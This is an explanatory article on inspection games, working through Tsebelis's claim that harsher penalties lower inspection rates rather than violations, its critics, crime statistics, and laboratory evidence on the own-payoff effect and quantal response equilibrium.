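# The own-payoff effect: why harsher penalties need not reduce violations in inspection games

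## The inspection game and how its equilibrium is found

An inspection game is a model of a conflict over a rule. One player, called the violator whether or not they break the rule, can gain by breaking it. The other, the inspector, can pay for a check that would reveal a violation, but would rather not pay when there is none. The model comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

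Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, trace early work on inspection games to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to monitor their arms control agreements. In the early models, an inspector had a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods, and an opponent could count the visits and cheat in at most one period. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in their survey *Inspection games*, also cover uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. In most of these settings the inspector cannot check everything and must decide how much to check.

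Social scientists later applied the game to ordinary law enforcement, largely because of its awkward prediction that a harsher penalty should make inspections rarer but leave violations as common as before. People in laboratory experiments have not behaved quite that way. The prediction and the dispute about it both depend on the game's equilibrium.

### A driver and a patrol

The political scientist Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, introduced the game by comparing two everyday decisions. In the first, someone without an umbrella decides whether to go out when rain is probable. The person can rely on the forecast when weighing getting wet against staying in, because the rain does not depend on who goes out. In the second, a driver in a hurry decides whether to speed when the police might be about. The chance of meeting a patrol depends on what drivers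 do, because police officers want to be on the road when people speed and would rather be elsewhere when nobody does. Tsebelis called treating the second case like the first the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

Four quantities describe the driver's situation and the patrol's:

- g is the gain from a violation (the time the driver saves);
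- p is the penalty if an inspection catches the violator (the fine);
- k is the cost of an inspection (an officer's hour at the roadside);
- r is the inspector's reward for catching a violation.

Each player has two options, which makes four possible outcomes. In each cell below, the violator's payoff comes first and the inspector's second.

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
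| **Violator violates** | g − p, r − k | g, 0 |
| **Violator complies** | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

A violator whom the inspector catches still keeps the gain g but pays p out of it. An inspection always uncovers a violation if there is one. An undetected violation does not lower the inspector's payoff, which is a simplification, since a police force presumably minds speeding even when it issues no tickets. Kolokoltsov and colleagues instead let inspections sometimes miss violations and have the inspector suffer a loss from each undetected crime. Under suitable conditions on the payoffs, the structure described below survives both changes.

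The game assumes that the penalty exceeds the gain from speeding (p > g), because otherwise the driver would speed even when certain of being stopped. It also assumes that the reward exceeds the cost of inspecting (r > k), because otherwise the officer would not stop even a driver who was certainly speeding. Both g and k are positive.

Numbers help from here on. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, ran a laboratory experiment with g = 5, k = 5 and r = 10, and in one of its conditions a penalty of p = 6. With those payoffs the table becomes:

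| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Violator violates** | −1, 5 | 5, 0 |
| **Violator complies** | 0, −5 | 0, 0 |

### Why no pair of certain choices is stable

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices at which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. The obvious way to look for one is to check, in each of the four cells, whether either player would gain by switching.

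Suppose the driver speeds while the patrol is out. The driver loses 1 and would get 0 by slowing down, so the driver slows down. The patrol now loses 5 by staying out while the driver obeys the law, so it returns to the station. With no patrol out, the driver can get 5 by speeding, and speeds again. The patrol would then get 5 by going back out, so it does, and both players are back where they started.

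In every cell, one player would gain by switching, and the switches run in a circle, so no pair of choices made with certainty is an equilibrium. Rauhut and Junker compare the game to a penalty kick in soccer. The goalkeeper wants to dive to the side where the ball goes and the kicker wants the opposite, so if either one's choice were known in advance, the other would take advantage of it.

### Choosing with a probability

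The solution is to let each player choose at random, with set probabilities. This is called a mixed strategy. The violator violates with probability x, the violation rate, and the inspector inspects with probability y, the inspection rate. A mixed equilibrium is a pair (x, y) at which neither player can gain by changing their own rate. Players compare options by expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

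The model does not require drivers to decide at random whether to speed. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, gives the standard explanation that the choice only needs to look random to an observer, and the player may have been quite sure of it all along. Some inspectors do choose at random. Rasmusen's examples are the American tax authority, which picks some returns for audit at random, and telephone companies that listen in on their operators at random to check whether they are polite.

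There is also a second way to read x and y, and it is often the more natural one. Instead of one driver who speeds half the time, imagine many drivers of whom half always speed and half never do. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, define x as the proportion of citizens who commit the crime and y as the proportion of inspectors who inspect. An officer who stops a car at random faces the same chance of finding a speeder on either reading, so the algebra does not change. (The share reading does need enough people. Half of the drivers can speed if there are two of them, but a share of five sixths needs at least six officers.)

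### Deriving the two rates

In equilibrium, a player who sometimes chooses one option and sometimes the other must get the same expected payoff from both, because otherwise they would always choose the better one. Each player's probability must therefore make the *other* player's two options equally good. This is the indifference condition, and Rasmusen calls using it to find the equilibrium the payoff-equating method.

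Start with the inspector, who meets a violation with probability x. An inspection then earns r − k, and with probability 1 − x it earns −k. So:

Expected payoff from inspecting = x(r − k) + (1 − x)(−k)

= xr − xk − k + xk

= xr − k

Not inspecting always pays 0. The inspector is indifferent when

xr − k = 0, which gives **x\* = k/r**.

If the probability of a violation is above k/r, inspecting gives the inspector a higher average payoff than not inspecting, so the inspector should always inspect. If it is below k/r, the inspector should never inspect.

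The violator faces an inspection with probability y, and a violation then pays g − p. With probability 1 − y there is no inspection and the violation pays g:

Expected payoff from violating = y(g − p) + (1 − y)g

= yg − yp + g − yg

= g − yp

Complying always pays 0. The violator is indifferent when

g − yp = 0, which gives **y\* = g/p**.

Because r > k and p > g, both numbers lie strictly between 0 and 1, as probabilities of mixed choices should.

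There are no other equilibria. If x were higher than k/r, the inspector would always inspect, and a violation would yield g − p, which is negative. The violator would then never violate, so x would be 0, a contradiction. If x were lower than k/r, the inspector would never inspect, a violation would yield g, and x would be 1, again a contradiction. So x must equal k/r. Since this is strictly between 0 and 1, the violator is mixing and must be indifferent between violating and complying, which fixes y at g/p.

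In the running example, x\* = 5/10 = 50% and y\* = 5/6, or about 83%. At these values, one of every two inspections finds a violation and earns 5, while the other finds nothing and loses 5, so the average payoff from inspecting is zero. Five of every six violations are inspected and lose the driver 1 each, while the sixth goes undetected and gains 5, so the average payoff from violating is also zero. If the two players choose independently, about 42% of encounters end with a caught violation, 42% with an inspection that finds nothing, 8% with an undetected violation, and 8% with a driver who complies and is not inspected.

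In equilibrium, the violation rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs, k and r, and the inspection rate depends only on the violator's payoffs, g and p. A harsher penalty changes only the violator's payoffs, so it should change the inspection rate but not the violation rate.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models ticket checks in Munich, where a passenger without a ticket saves the fare and risks the fine. The gain g is the fare and the penalty p is the fine, so the equilibrium share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine. Avenhaus reports that the actual Munich figures came close to this. The equilibrium prediction for passengers fitted less well. The fines go to the transport association, so in equilibrium they should just cover the cost of the checks, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that they covered only about half. Taken at face value,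 this means that inspectors were finding about half as many fare dodgers per check as the equilibrium requires. The game assumes that passengers cannot tell in advance whether they will be checked, but Avenhaus suspects that the checks were not really random, because habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked.

### Why an indifferent player would keep to the odds

At the equilibrium the driver gets zero from either speeding or complying, and so has no reason to speed exactly half the time rather than 30% of the time or always. Rasmusen finds this more troubling than the complaint about dice. A driver who changes the probability of speeding loses nothing as long as the inspector does not react, but the inspector will react, and the equilibrium no longer holds.

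One answer relies on that reaction. If the violation rate in the example rose to 60%, an inspection would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 5 = 1, inspectors would check everybody, and each violation would lose 1. If the rate fell to 40%, an inspection would be worth −1, inspectors would not inspect, and compliant drivers would be passing up a gain of 5. Tsebelis argues that each player mixes to stop the opponent from guessing their choice. I think most readers will find this convincing for a goalkeeper but less so for a single driver among thousands, whose habits no patrol will notice. The reaction explains why the overall rate cannot stay far from 50% for long, but it gives no individual a reason to aim at 50%.

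In 1973, John Harsanyi showed that a mixed equilibrium can arise without players having a reason to randomize at the equilibrium odds. His argument is called purification. Suppose that payoffs differ slightly from person to person and that each player knows only their own. One driver may be a little later for work than another, and one officer may mind the cold a little more. Almost everyone then has a strictly better option and takes it. As the differences shrink, the shares of people who take each option approach the odds of the mixed equilibrium.

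Tsebelis applies the argument to officers and drivers. Reny and Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, combine it with the older idea of concealment. In their version, players differ in how likely they think it is that the opponent will find out their mixed strategy, and again almost every player strictly prefers what they do.

Purification still assumes that players work out their best choice against the right odds. Tsebelis claims that drivers and police reach the same two rates even if they merely compare, period by period, which option gave the higher payoff and switch to it. Ishikawa and Fontanari get a weaker result. In their model, people imitate others who did better, and in very large populations the two shares keep circling k/r and g/p without settling there. When more than k/r of the drivers speed, inspecting gives the higher payoff, so the share of inspectors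 who inspect grows. Once that share passes g/p, speeding gives the lower payoff, so fewer drivers speed. Inspecting then becomes the worse option, fewer inspectors inspect, and speeding rises again. Whole populations thus follow the same cycle as in the payoff table.

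## Why a higher penalty lowers inspections and not violations

Most people expect a harsher penalty to reduce violations. The modern economic analysis of punishment began with a model that supports this expectation. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968, treats crime as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence if they expect more from it than from using their time and money in some other way. Offenders have the same basic motives as everybody else, but their benefits and costs differ.

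In the notation of the inspection game, the expected payoff from a violation is g − yp. Becker's formula also covers people who like or dislike risk, but a higher penalty lowers the payoff for them too. Suppose that the police stop 83% of speeding drivers and that some drivers gain more from speeding than others. Everyone who gains more than about 5 will speed if the penalty is 6, but only drivers who gain more than about 20.8 will speed if it is 25.

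In Becker's model, the authorities can raise y, the share of offences that end in a conviction, by spending more on police officers, judges and equipment. They choose y and p together to minimise the total loss from crime, which includes the harm done by offences and the cost of catching and punishing offenders. If offenders care only about their average payoff, they respond only to the product yp, so a government can halve y, double p, and have the same number of offences with fewer police. Becker thought this might explain why eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Anglo-Saxon countries punished convicts so severely while catching so few offenders, since they faced constant political pressure to keep police spending low.

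In Becker's model, harsher penalties combined with fewer inspections can leave crime unchanged, but only if a government sets both. If the government raised the penalty and kept the chance of detection the same, violations would fall.

### The chance of an inspection is somebody's choice

Tsebelis objects that forecasting with y held fixed is the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, because officers respond to what drivers do. He traces the mistake to the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty, which Leonard Savage set out in 1954. That theory assumes that the possible states of the world do not depend on what the decision maker does.

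Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment about two boxes, shows what it means to assume that an outcome does not depend on a person's choice. An open box holds a thousand dollars, and a closed box holds either a million dollars or nothing. A person may take both boxes or only the closed one. If the contents do not depend on the choice, taking both always yields a thousand dollars more. But suppose a demon fills the closed box only when it expects the person to leave the open one, and it has guessed right in all of a million past trials. In those trials, people who took both boxes left with a thousand dollars, and people who took only the closed one left with a million. Tsebelis argues that policing, like the contents of the demon's box and unlike rain, depends on what people choose.

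Tsebelis anticipates the objection that the police do not react to any single driver. One driver among thousands can treat the chance of a patrol, y, as fixed, like the chance of rain, and for that driver g − yp is the right calculation. But a legislator makes a mistake by using the same calculation to forecast how all drivers will respond to a higher fine. If they all slow down, the police have less reason to patrol, and y changes.

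### Raising the penalty from 6 to 25

In the running example, with a penalty of 6, half of the drivers speed in equilibrium and patrols check 83% of drivers. Suppose the legislature raises the fine to 25. If patrols keep checking at the same rate, a driver who speeds now expects a payoff of 5 − 0.83 × 25, a loss of about 15.8, instead of breaking even, so drivers stop speeding. This is the effect in Becker's model, and Tsebelis agrees that it is plausible in the short run.

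The patrols are now checking drivers who obey the law and lose 5 on each inspection, so officers go back to the station and the inspection rate falls. It can fall a long way before speeding becomes attractive again:

| Inspection rate | Expected payoff from speeding, p = 6 | Expected payoff from speeding, p = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 0 | −15.8 |
| 50% | 2 | −7.5 |
| 30% | 3.2 | −2.5 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 0 |
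| 10% | 4.4 | 2.5 |

With the higher fine, speeding loses money until the inspection rate falls to 20%. Below 20%, speeding is worthwhile and drivers start again. Once more than half of them speed, inspections are worthwhile too and the patrols return. The only rates at which neither side has a reason to change are 50% violation and 20% inspection. The rates may cycle around these values without settling, as in Ishikawa and Fontanari's imitation model, but the higher fine still lowers the centre of the cycle from 83% to 20% inspection and leaves it at 50% violation.

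In equilibrium, a higher penalty lowers the inspection rate (g/p) and leaves the violation rate (k/r) unchanged.

| | p = 6 | p = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate (x) | 50% | 50% |
| Inspection rate (y) | 83% | 20% |
| Expected punishment per violation (y × p) | 5 | 5 |
| Inspection cost per encounter (y × k) | 4.2 | 1 |
| Inspector's rewards per encounter (x × y × r) | 4.2 | 1 |
| Caught violations per 100 encounters | 42 | 10 |
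| Undetected violations per 100 encounters | 8 | 40 |

The expected punishment is 5 in both columns because drivers are indifferent only when it equals the gain g. So when the fine is about four times as large, there are about a quarter as many inspections, and the average speeder is exactly as well off as before.

The higher penalty cuts the cost of inspections from 4.2 to 1 per encounter. The inspector does not benefit, because the rewards from inspecting fall by the same amount. Whether anyone else benefits depends on what the reward is. If it is a bonus that the police department pays its officers, the money only moves from one to the other, and the officers' time is a real saving. If the reward stands for something valuable in itself, such as stolen money that the police recover, society loses that value while saving the cost of inspections. Speeding does as much harm as before, but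 four in five speeders now go uncaught instead of one in six.

Tsebelis argues that managers who understood the game would raise penalties to spend less on monitoring, without expecting better behaviour. They might also weigh that saving against the anxiety that severe penalties cause their staff.

### Rewards for complying, and the inspector's own payoffs

Tsebelis reaches the same conclusion about rewarding compliance, and he uses it to argue against sociologists who recommend welfare policies to make crime less attractive. Suppose a driver who obeys the limit receives 2 whether or not a patrol is present. Speeding must then also be worth 2 on average, so g − yp = 2 and y = (5 − 2)/p. At a penalty of 25, the inspection rate falls from 20% to 12%. The violation rate stays at 50% because the reward for complying does not affect what an inspection is worth to the police.

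The violation rate does depend on the inspector's payoffs. If a new speed camera cuts the cost of an inspection from 5 to 2, the equilibrium violation rate falls from 50% to 20%. If the reward for a catch doubles from 10 to 20, it falls to 25%. Neither change affects the equilibrium inspection rate, which remains g/p. When inspections become cheaper, the inspector checks more often at first, but drivers respond by speeding less until only one check in five finds a speeder. A check then earns 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, which just covers its cost.

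Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, concludes that a government that wants less crime has to change the payoffs of the police. This applies most strongly when an inspection costs more than the reward for a catch, because the inspector then never inspects, everyone violates, and no penalty makes any difference.

### What the result assumes

The argument above needs four premises:

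- **Simultaneous choice.** Neither player can fix a rate in advance and be sure to keep to it.
- **Known payoffs.** Each player knows what the other stands to gain and lose.
- **A penalty that does not reach the inspector.** The fine changes the violator's payoff only. A police force that keeps the fines it collects would have a different k/r after a rise in p.
- **A penalty above the gain.** The violator would comply if an inspection were certain.

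Tsebelis differs most clearly from his critics in assuming that the police and drivers choose simultaneously. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, show that the penalty result fails if the police move first. In their version, the police announce how much they will enforce the law and keep to it, even when drivers have responded and enforcement is no longer in the police's interest.

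Tsebelis had already considered police who choose first, and he thought the result still held. If the police picked any rate above g/p, he argued, the public would stop speeding and the police would then want to patrol less. Both sides agree that the police would be tempted to cut patrols, but they disagree about whether the police would do so. Tullock (1995), in *Further Comments on Penalty and Crime*, objects that Tsebelis's police behave as though nobody supervised them, which is false of real police. A supervisor who requires a certain number of patrols could in principle stop officers from cutting back. Real patrols and drivers also meet repeatedly, which neither side's basic model includes.

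### A penalty smaller than the gain

This result depends on the penalty exceeding the gain. Suppose that in the running example the fine for speeding is 4 and the gain is 5. A driver who is certain to be stopped still comes out 1 ahead, so everyone speeds. An inspection that finds a speeder earns 5, so the patrols check everyone. Each player has a clear best choice, so neither needs to mix.

| Penalty | Violation rate | Inspection rate |
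|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 50% | 83% |
| 25 | 50% | 20% |

Raising the fine from 4 to 6 halves the violation rate, but raising it from 6 to 25 leaves the rate unchanged. The whole effect comes at p = g, because a driver who is sure of being inspected prefers to comply only if the fine exceeds the gain from the violation. At a fine of exactly 5, that driver is indifferent, and any violation rate from 50% to 100% is an equilibrium. Tsebelis recognises this threshold when he discusses economic sanctions between countries. If sanctions cost the target country less than it gains from its behaviour, it will misbehave all the time. Once they cost more than that gain, making them harsher will not change how often it misbehaves.

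In practice, drivers gain different amounts from speeding, so a fine can exceed one driver's gain but not another's. Suppose that 70% of drivers gain 10 from speeding and the rest gain 5. With a fine of 6, the first group speeds even when inspection is certain, so the patrols inspect everybody, the second group complies, and the violation rate is 70%. If the fine rises to 25, the inspection rate falls to 40%, at which the drivers who gain 10 just break even, and the violation rate falls to k/r, here 50%. A higher penalty therefore reduces violations as long as drivers who would speed even if inspection were certain make up more than k/r of all drivers, and after that it reduces only inspections.

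Without a fine, everyone in the example would speed, so the penalty result does not imply that a government could abolish fines without increasing violations.

### Larger changes and more than two options

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen named the penalty result the "Payoff Irrelevance Proposition". They argue that even if both sides choose simultaneously, it holds only when the players choose among a few separate options and the payoffs change by a small enough amount. They compare the violator to a shopper who finds apples too expensive. After the price drops, the shopper may still buy none if the shop sells apples only in lots of 50, but might buy two or three if it sells them singly.

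A third option in the running example shows why the size of the change matters. Suppose that drivers can also go slightly over the limit, and that the police earn less for catching them than an inspection costs:

| Driver's option | Gain | Penalty if caught | Inspector's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go slightly over | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Go far over | 5 | p | 10 |

With p = 6 and an inspection rate of 83%, going slightly over the limit has an expected payoff of 2 − 0.83 × 4 = −1.3, so nobody does it. Half of the drivers go far over and half obey the limit, as before. If p rises to 8, the inspection rate drops to 62.5%, but going slightly over still has a negative expected payoff, and the drivers' behavior does not change.

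Once p passes 10, the inspection rate would have to fall below 50%, where going slightly over the limit has a higher payoff than obeying it, so the drivers who used to obey switch to going slightly over. In the equilibrium at p = 25, five in six drivers go slightly over, one in six goes far over, and the inspection rate is one in seven. The higher fine has cut serious speeding from 50% to 17%, but nobody obeys the limit any more. If p then rises to 50, the inspection rate falls again and drivers' behavior does not change.

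*Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx 2002) proves a more general version of this. In its model, firms or individuals can spend various amounts on complying with a rule, for example on reducing pollution, and the agency cannot commit to an inspection rate. The fines determine which levels of spending the firms or individuals mix between, and the costs and benefits of inspecting determine how often they choose each level. Small changes in the fines therefore change only the agency's behavior, as Tsebelis said, but large enough changes also change the behavior of the firms or individuals, as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen said.

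Franckx also finds cases in which the agency inspects everyone and people still comply only partly, because the fine for falling a little short costs them less than full compliance. Large enough changes in the fines change behaviour in these cases too. Doubling all the fines can make full compliance worth its cost, although the agency may then have no reason to inspect.

The two sides were closer on this point than their exchange suggests. In his 1989 article, Tsebelis considers a game with several crimes and says that changing the penalties would have no impact on the criminals. But under the theorem he offers in support, a player whose payoffs change will either keep the same odds or start choosing among different options. The second happens above p = 10 in the example.

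Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, replied to his critics with two new models. One gives the players several strategies. The other has incomplete information on both sides: neither the police nor the public know exactly what the other's payoffs are. He reports that a change in penalties affects police behavior but not crime in both models. According to Franckx, the 1993 article describes a credible model in which even large changes in penalties do not change the criminals' odds of offending.

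### Where the cost of inspecting rises

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also consider criminals and police who can choose any level of crime or enforcement on a continuous scale. They find equilibria in which no player randomizes and higher penalties do reduce crime. Franckx reports that Tsebelis attributes this to non-linear payoffs, meaning that a player's payoff does not change at a constant rate as crime or enforcement changes.

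So far, every inspection in the running example has cost 5. Suppose instead that the cost rises steadily from 2.5 for the first inspection to 5.5 for the last, because officers already on the road can do the first ones but later ones require overtime. The police keep inspecting until the next inspection costs as much as they expect to earn from it, which is xr.

At a penalty of 6, drivers break even when the inspection rate is 83%. The next inspection then costs 2.5 + 0.83 × 3 = 5, so the violation rate is 5/10 = 50%, as before. At a penalty of 25, drivers break even when the inspection rate is 20%. The next inspection then costs 2.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.1, so the police are willing to carry it out even if only 31% of drivers speed. The higher penalty therefore reduces violations from 50% to 31%.

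The original result therefore depends on every inspection costing the same. If each additional inspection costs more than the last, a higher penalty lets the police drop their most expensive inspections first, and the cheaper ones that remain are worth doing at a lower violation rate. Tsebelis is right that the disagreement comes from the shape of the payoffs, but rising costs seem at least as likely as constant ones for a police force with a fixed number of officers.

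The same calculation shows when uncertainty about payoffs matters. If only the drivers differ, and the inspectors have the same cost and reward, the violation rate is still k/r. Half of the drivers speed, those with the most to gain, and the inspection rate adjusts until the driver in the middle breaks even. If the inspectors also differ, with costs that are spread evenly between 2.5 and 5.5 and known only to themselves, those with the lowest costs inspect first. A higher penalty again reduces violations from 50% to 31%, for the same reason as with overtime.

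Incomplete information on both sides therefore does not by itself guarantee the penalty result. Tsebelis's 1989 claim holds up better because it covers only the limit in which the uncertainty shrinks to nothing. As the inspectors' costs converge on 5, the violation rate returns to 50% at either penalty.

### What crime statistics show

Tsebelis found indirect support for the result in researchers' failure to establish that severe penalties deter. He quotes Daniel Nagin's 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, which judged the evidence too weak to confirm a deterrent effect or estimate its size. In a later review of research on imprisonment, Durlauf and Nagin report overwhelming evidence of deterrence across a range of contexts but little evidence that more severe punishment deters strongly.

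Becker, however, cites two studies, by Smigel and Ehrlich, of seven felonies in American states. Offences fell when punishment was more likely or more severe, and likelihood usually had the larger effect.

None of this shows which of the two models is right. A weak response to severity is compatible with Becker's model, in which offenders who enjoy risk respond less to the size of a punishment than to its likelihood. The response is also hard to measure because, as Tsebelis points out, legislatures tend to toughen penalties when crime is rising. Harsh penalties could therefore appear to go with more crime even if they reduce it.

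The inspection rate is a sharper test between Tsebelis's model and Becker's. If Tsebelis is right, officers should inspect less after a penalty goes up, without anyone ordering them to. In Becker's model, the chance of detection falls only if the authorities decide to spend less on it.

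## What the own-payoff effect is

Experimenters use "own-payoff effect" for people's tendency to choose an option more often when their own payoff from it rises, and less often when it falls. This departs from the mixed equilibrium, in which a player's own payoffs have no effect on that player's own odds. In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) call it the most common way in which players depart from the equilibrium in games of this type when the equilibrium odds are not exactly even.

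A higher penalty lowers the violator's payoff from a violation, so a violator who shows the own-payoff effect will violate less. The effect therefore works against the result that harsher penalties need not reduce violations.

Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, distinguishes two effects of changing a player's incentives. A "strategic incentive-effect" is a change in what the other player does, while an "own incentive-effect" is a change in what the player does. The penalty result is a strategic incentive-effect without an own incentive-effect. Both effects occurred in Rauhut's experiment on rewards for inspectors.

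People also respond to their own payoffs in Becker's model, but the own-payoff effect is more surprising because it appears in games where the other player can respond.

### Changing one prize in matching pennies

Most of the early evidence comes from a simpler game called matching pennies. Two players each pick one of two options, and one player wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The inspection game has the same structure, with the inspector wanting a match and the violator wanting a mismatch.

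Jack Ochs published the experiment that later work builds on in 1995. His row player chose up or down, and his column player chose left or right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | X, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Ochs ran three versions of the game that differed only in X, the prize the row player wins when the choices are up and left. X was 1, 9 or 4. If the column player chooses right with probability q, up is worth X(1 − q) to the row player and down is worth q. These are equal when q is 50% for X = 1, 90% for X = 9 and 80% for X = 4, so a bigger prize for the row player should make the column player choose right more often. The column player's own prizes are 1 in every version, and only an even split between up and down makes the column player indifferent between left and right. The row player should therefore choose up half of the time however large X is.

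Sixteen people played each version, keeping the same role throughout and meeting randomly chosen opponents over 56 to 64 rounds. They stated how many times in the next ten rounds they would take each option, rather than choosing round by round, so they could mix deliberately. Row players chose up more often when X was larger. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (2023) reports a share of about 63% in the version with the big prize, where the equilibrium share is 50%.

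Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, found a much larger effect when 50 people played only once. In the baseline game, the winner got 80 cents and the loser 40, and both sides split their choices almost evenly, as the equilibrium predicts. Goeree and Holt then changed only one of the row player's 80-cent prizes. When they raised it to $3.20, 96% of row players chose the option that could win it. When they lowered it to 44 cents, 92% chose the other option. In equilibrium, row players would choose each option 50% of the time in all three games. Most column players guessed what the row players would do and chose accordingly.

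The near-perfect fit in the baseline game is weak evidence for the equilibrium, because almost any theory predicts an even split when the two options have matching prizes. Only the games with unequal prizes distinguish a player who keeps the opponent indifferent from one who chooses without much thought.

### Whether experience removes it

The effect shrinks when people play repeatedly, perhaps because row players who first go for the $3.20 reconsider after a few losses. In experiments with many rounds, row players departed from the equilibrium by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points, compared with more than 40 in Goeree and Holt's single round.

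The effect still appeared when Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber ran a repeated version in 2000 with groups of 12 at the California Institute of Technology. Across the sessions that Goeree and colleagues list, row players chose the option with their big prize an average of 64% of the time in the game where that prize was 90 cents and 55% in the game where it was 40 cents. The comparison is rough, because only two sessions used the smaller prize, and row players chose that option 46% of the time in one and 64% in the other.

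The column players in the same sessions also responded to the row player's prize. In equilibrium, they would choose right 90% of the time with the larger prize and 80% with the smaller one, but they did so about 77% and 68% of the time. The strategic effect was thus about as large as the equilibrium predicts, even though both rates were lower than predicted and the own-payoff effect was also present.

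The clearest counter-example is *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China*, which reports a 2012 experiment at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Students played Goeree and Holt's two lopsided games for 50 rounds each. With the $3.20 prize, row players were on average only three percentage points from an even split, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the first round they showed some preference for the option with their own highest payoff, but most of that preference disappeared within two rounds. Column players were further from the equilibrium. In one session they chose right 71% of the time instead of the predicted 87.5%, but they moved toward the prediction by about one percentage point every four rounds.

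The experimenters suggest that people from collectivist cultures are better at taking another person's point of view, which helps in finding the equilibrium because a player has to look at the opponent's payoffs. But they had no matching group outside China, so they are comparing their results with those from other researchers' laboratories and procedures. Row players with formal training in game theory were also closer to the equilibrium, which suggests that training explains at least some of the result. The experimenters also say their data are too noisy to confirm or reject an own-payoff effect between the two games.

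### Quantal response equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, a player who gains even slightly more from one option always takes it. McKelvey and Palfrey relaxed this assumption in 1995 with the quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but not always. Each player responds to the other's actual choice probabilities, including mistakes.

The usual version relies on the logit formula. If violating has an expected payoff of V and complying has an expected payoff of C, the probability of a violation is

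x = e^(λV) / (e^(λV) + e^(λC))

The parameter λ is the precision of the players' choices. At λ = 0 they ignore payoffs and choose each option half the time, and as λ grows they come closer to always choosing the better option. Goeree and colleagues use an error parameter μ, which is 1/λ. With λ = 0.2 per point, a player chooses the better option 55% of the time when it is better by 1 point and 73% of the time when it is better by 5 points.

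With the inspection game's expected payoffs of g − yp for violating, xr − k for inspecting and 0 for the alternatives, the two conditions are

x = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(g − yp)))

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(xr − k)))

Repeated substitution finds the solution, which has no simple formula. In the running example with p = 6 and λ = 0.2, we start from the Nash inspection rate of 83%. Speeding then has an average payoff of 0, so half of the drivers speed. Inspecting also has a payoff of 0, so half of the officers inspect. At that lower inspection rate, the payoff from speeding is 2, and 60% of drivers speed. After a few more rounds, the violation rate settles at 59% and the inspection rate at 54%.

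When the penalty rises to 25 and the inspection rate is 54%, drivers who speed lose 8.6 on average, and only 15% of drivers speed. Officers respond by inspecting 33% of the time, which brings speeding back up to 34%. The swings get smaller until the rates settle at 28% speeding and 39% inspection. The higher penalty cuts speeding by about half, and it lowers inspections much less than the Nash equilibrium predicts.

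Officers whose choices are noisy inspect more than half of the time only if inspecting is profitable, which requires more than half of the drivers to speed. By the same logic, they inspect less than half of the time only if fewer than half speed. At a penalty of 6, it takes frequent inspections to keep drivers nearly indifferent between speeding and complying, so the violation rate must be above 50%. At a penalty of 25, occasional inspections are enough, so the rate must be below 50%. The switch happens at a penalty of 10, where the inspection and violation rates are both 50% in the Nash and quantal response equilibria.

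The size of the effect depends heavily on the precision:

| Precision λ | Violation rate, p = 6 | Inspection rate, p = 6 | Violation rate, p = 25 | Inspection rate, p = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin toss) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 59% | 54% | 28% | 39% |
| 1 | 61% | 76% | 37% | 22% |
| 10 | 52% | 83% | 49% | 20% |
| No mistakes (Nash) | 50% | 83% | 50% | 20% |

The penalty has no effect on violations if people are completely careless or completely precise, and a large effect in between. The precision of 0.2 used here is only an illustration. The right value can't be worked out from the payoffs, so an experimenter has to estimate it from people's choices, and it changes with the unit of payment. Goeree and colleagues point out that the estimated error would be 100 times as high if payoffs were measured in cents instead of dollars.

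The noise can also represent the small private differences in payoffs from Harsanyi's purification argument. If those differences follow a particular bell-like distribution, the choice probabilities an observer sees will follow the logit formula exactly, even though nobody makes a mistake. Harsanyi let the differences shrink to zero, while quantal response equilibrium keeps them at a noticeable size.

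### Risk aversion

Quantal response equilibrium fits the matching-pennies data much better than the Nash equilibrium. But when Goeree and colleagues fitted it to Ochs's three games, it predicted a larger own-payoff effect than his players had shown. The players seemed to value the big prize at less than its face value.

Risk aversion would explain that. A risk-averse person prefers a safe payment to a gamble with the same average, because each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before. If satisfaction grows with the square root of the prize, a prize of 9 is worth only three times as much as a prize of 1, so it influences the row player less than it would if satisfaction rose in proportion to the prize.

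Ochs tried to rule out risk aversion by paying people in lottery tickets. Each ticket raises the chance of winning a fixed cash prize, so in theory twice as many tickets should be exactly twice as good. Goeree and colleagues doubt that this worked. They estimated risk aversion separately for Ochs's games, for the games of McKelvey and his colleagues, and for a new game of their own. On a scale where 0 means no risk aversion and 0.5 means that utility is the square root of the payoff, the three estimates were 0.42, 0.43 and 0.44.

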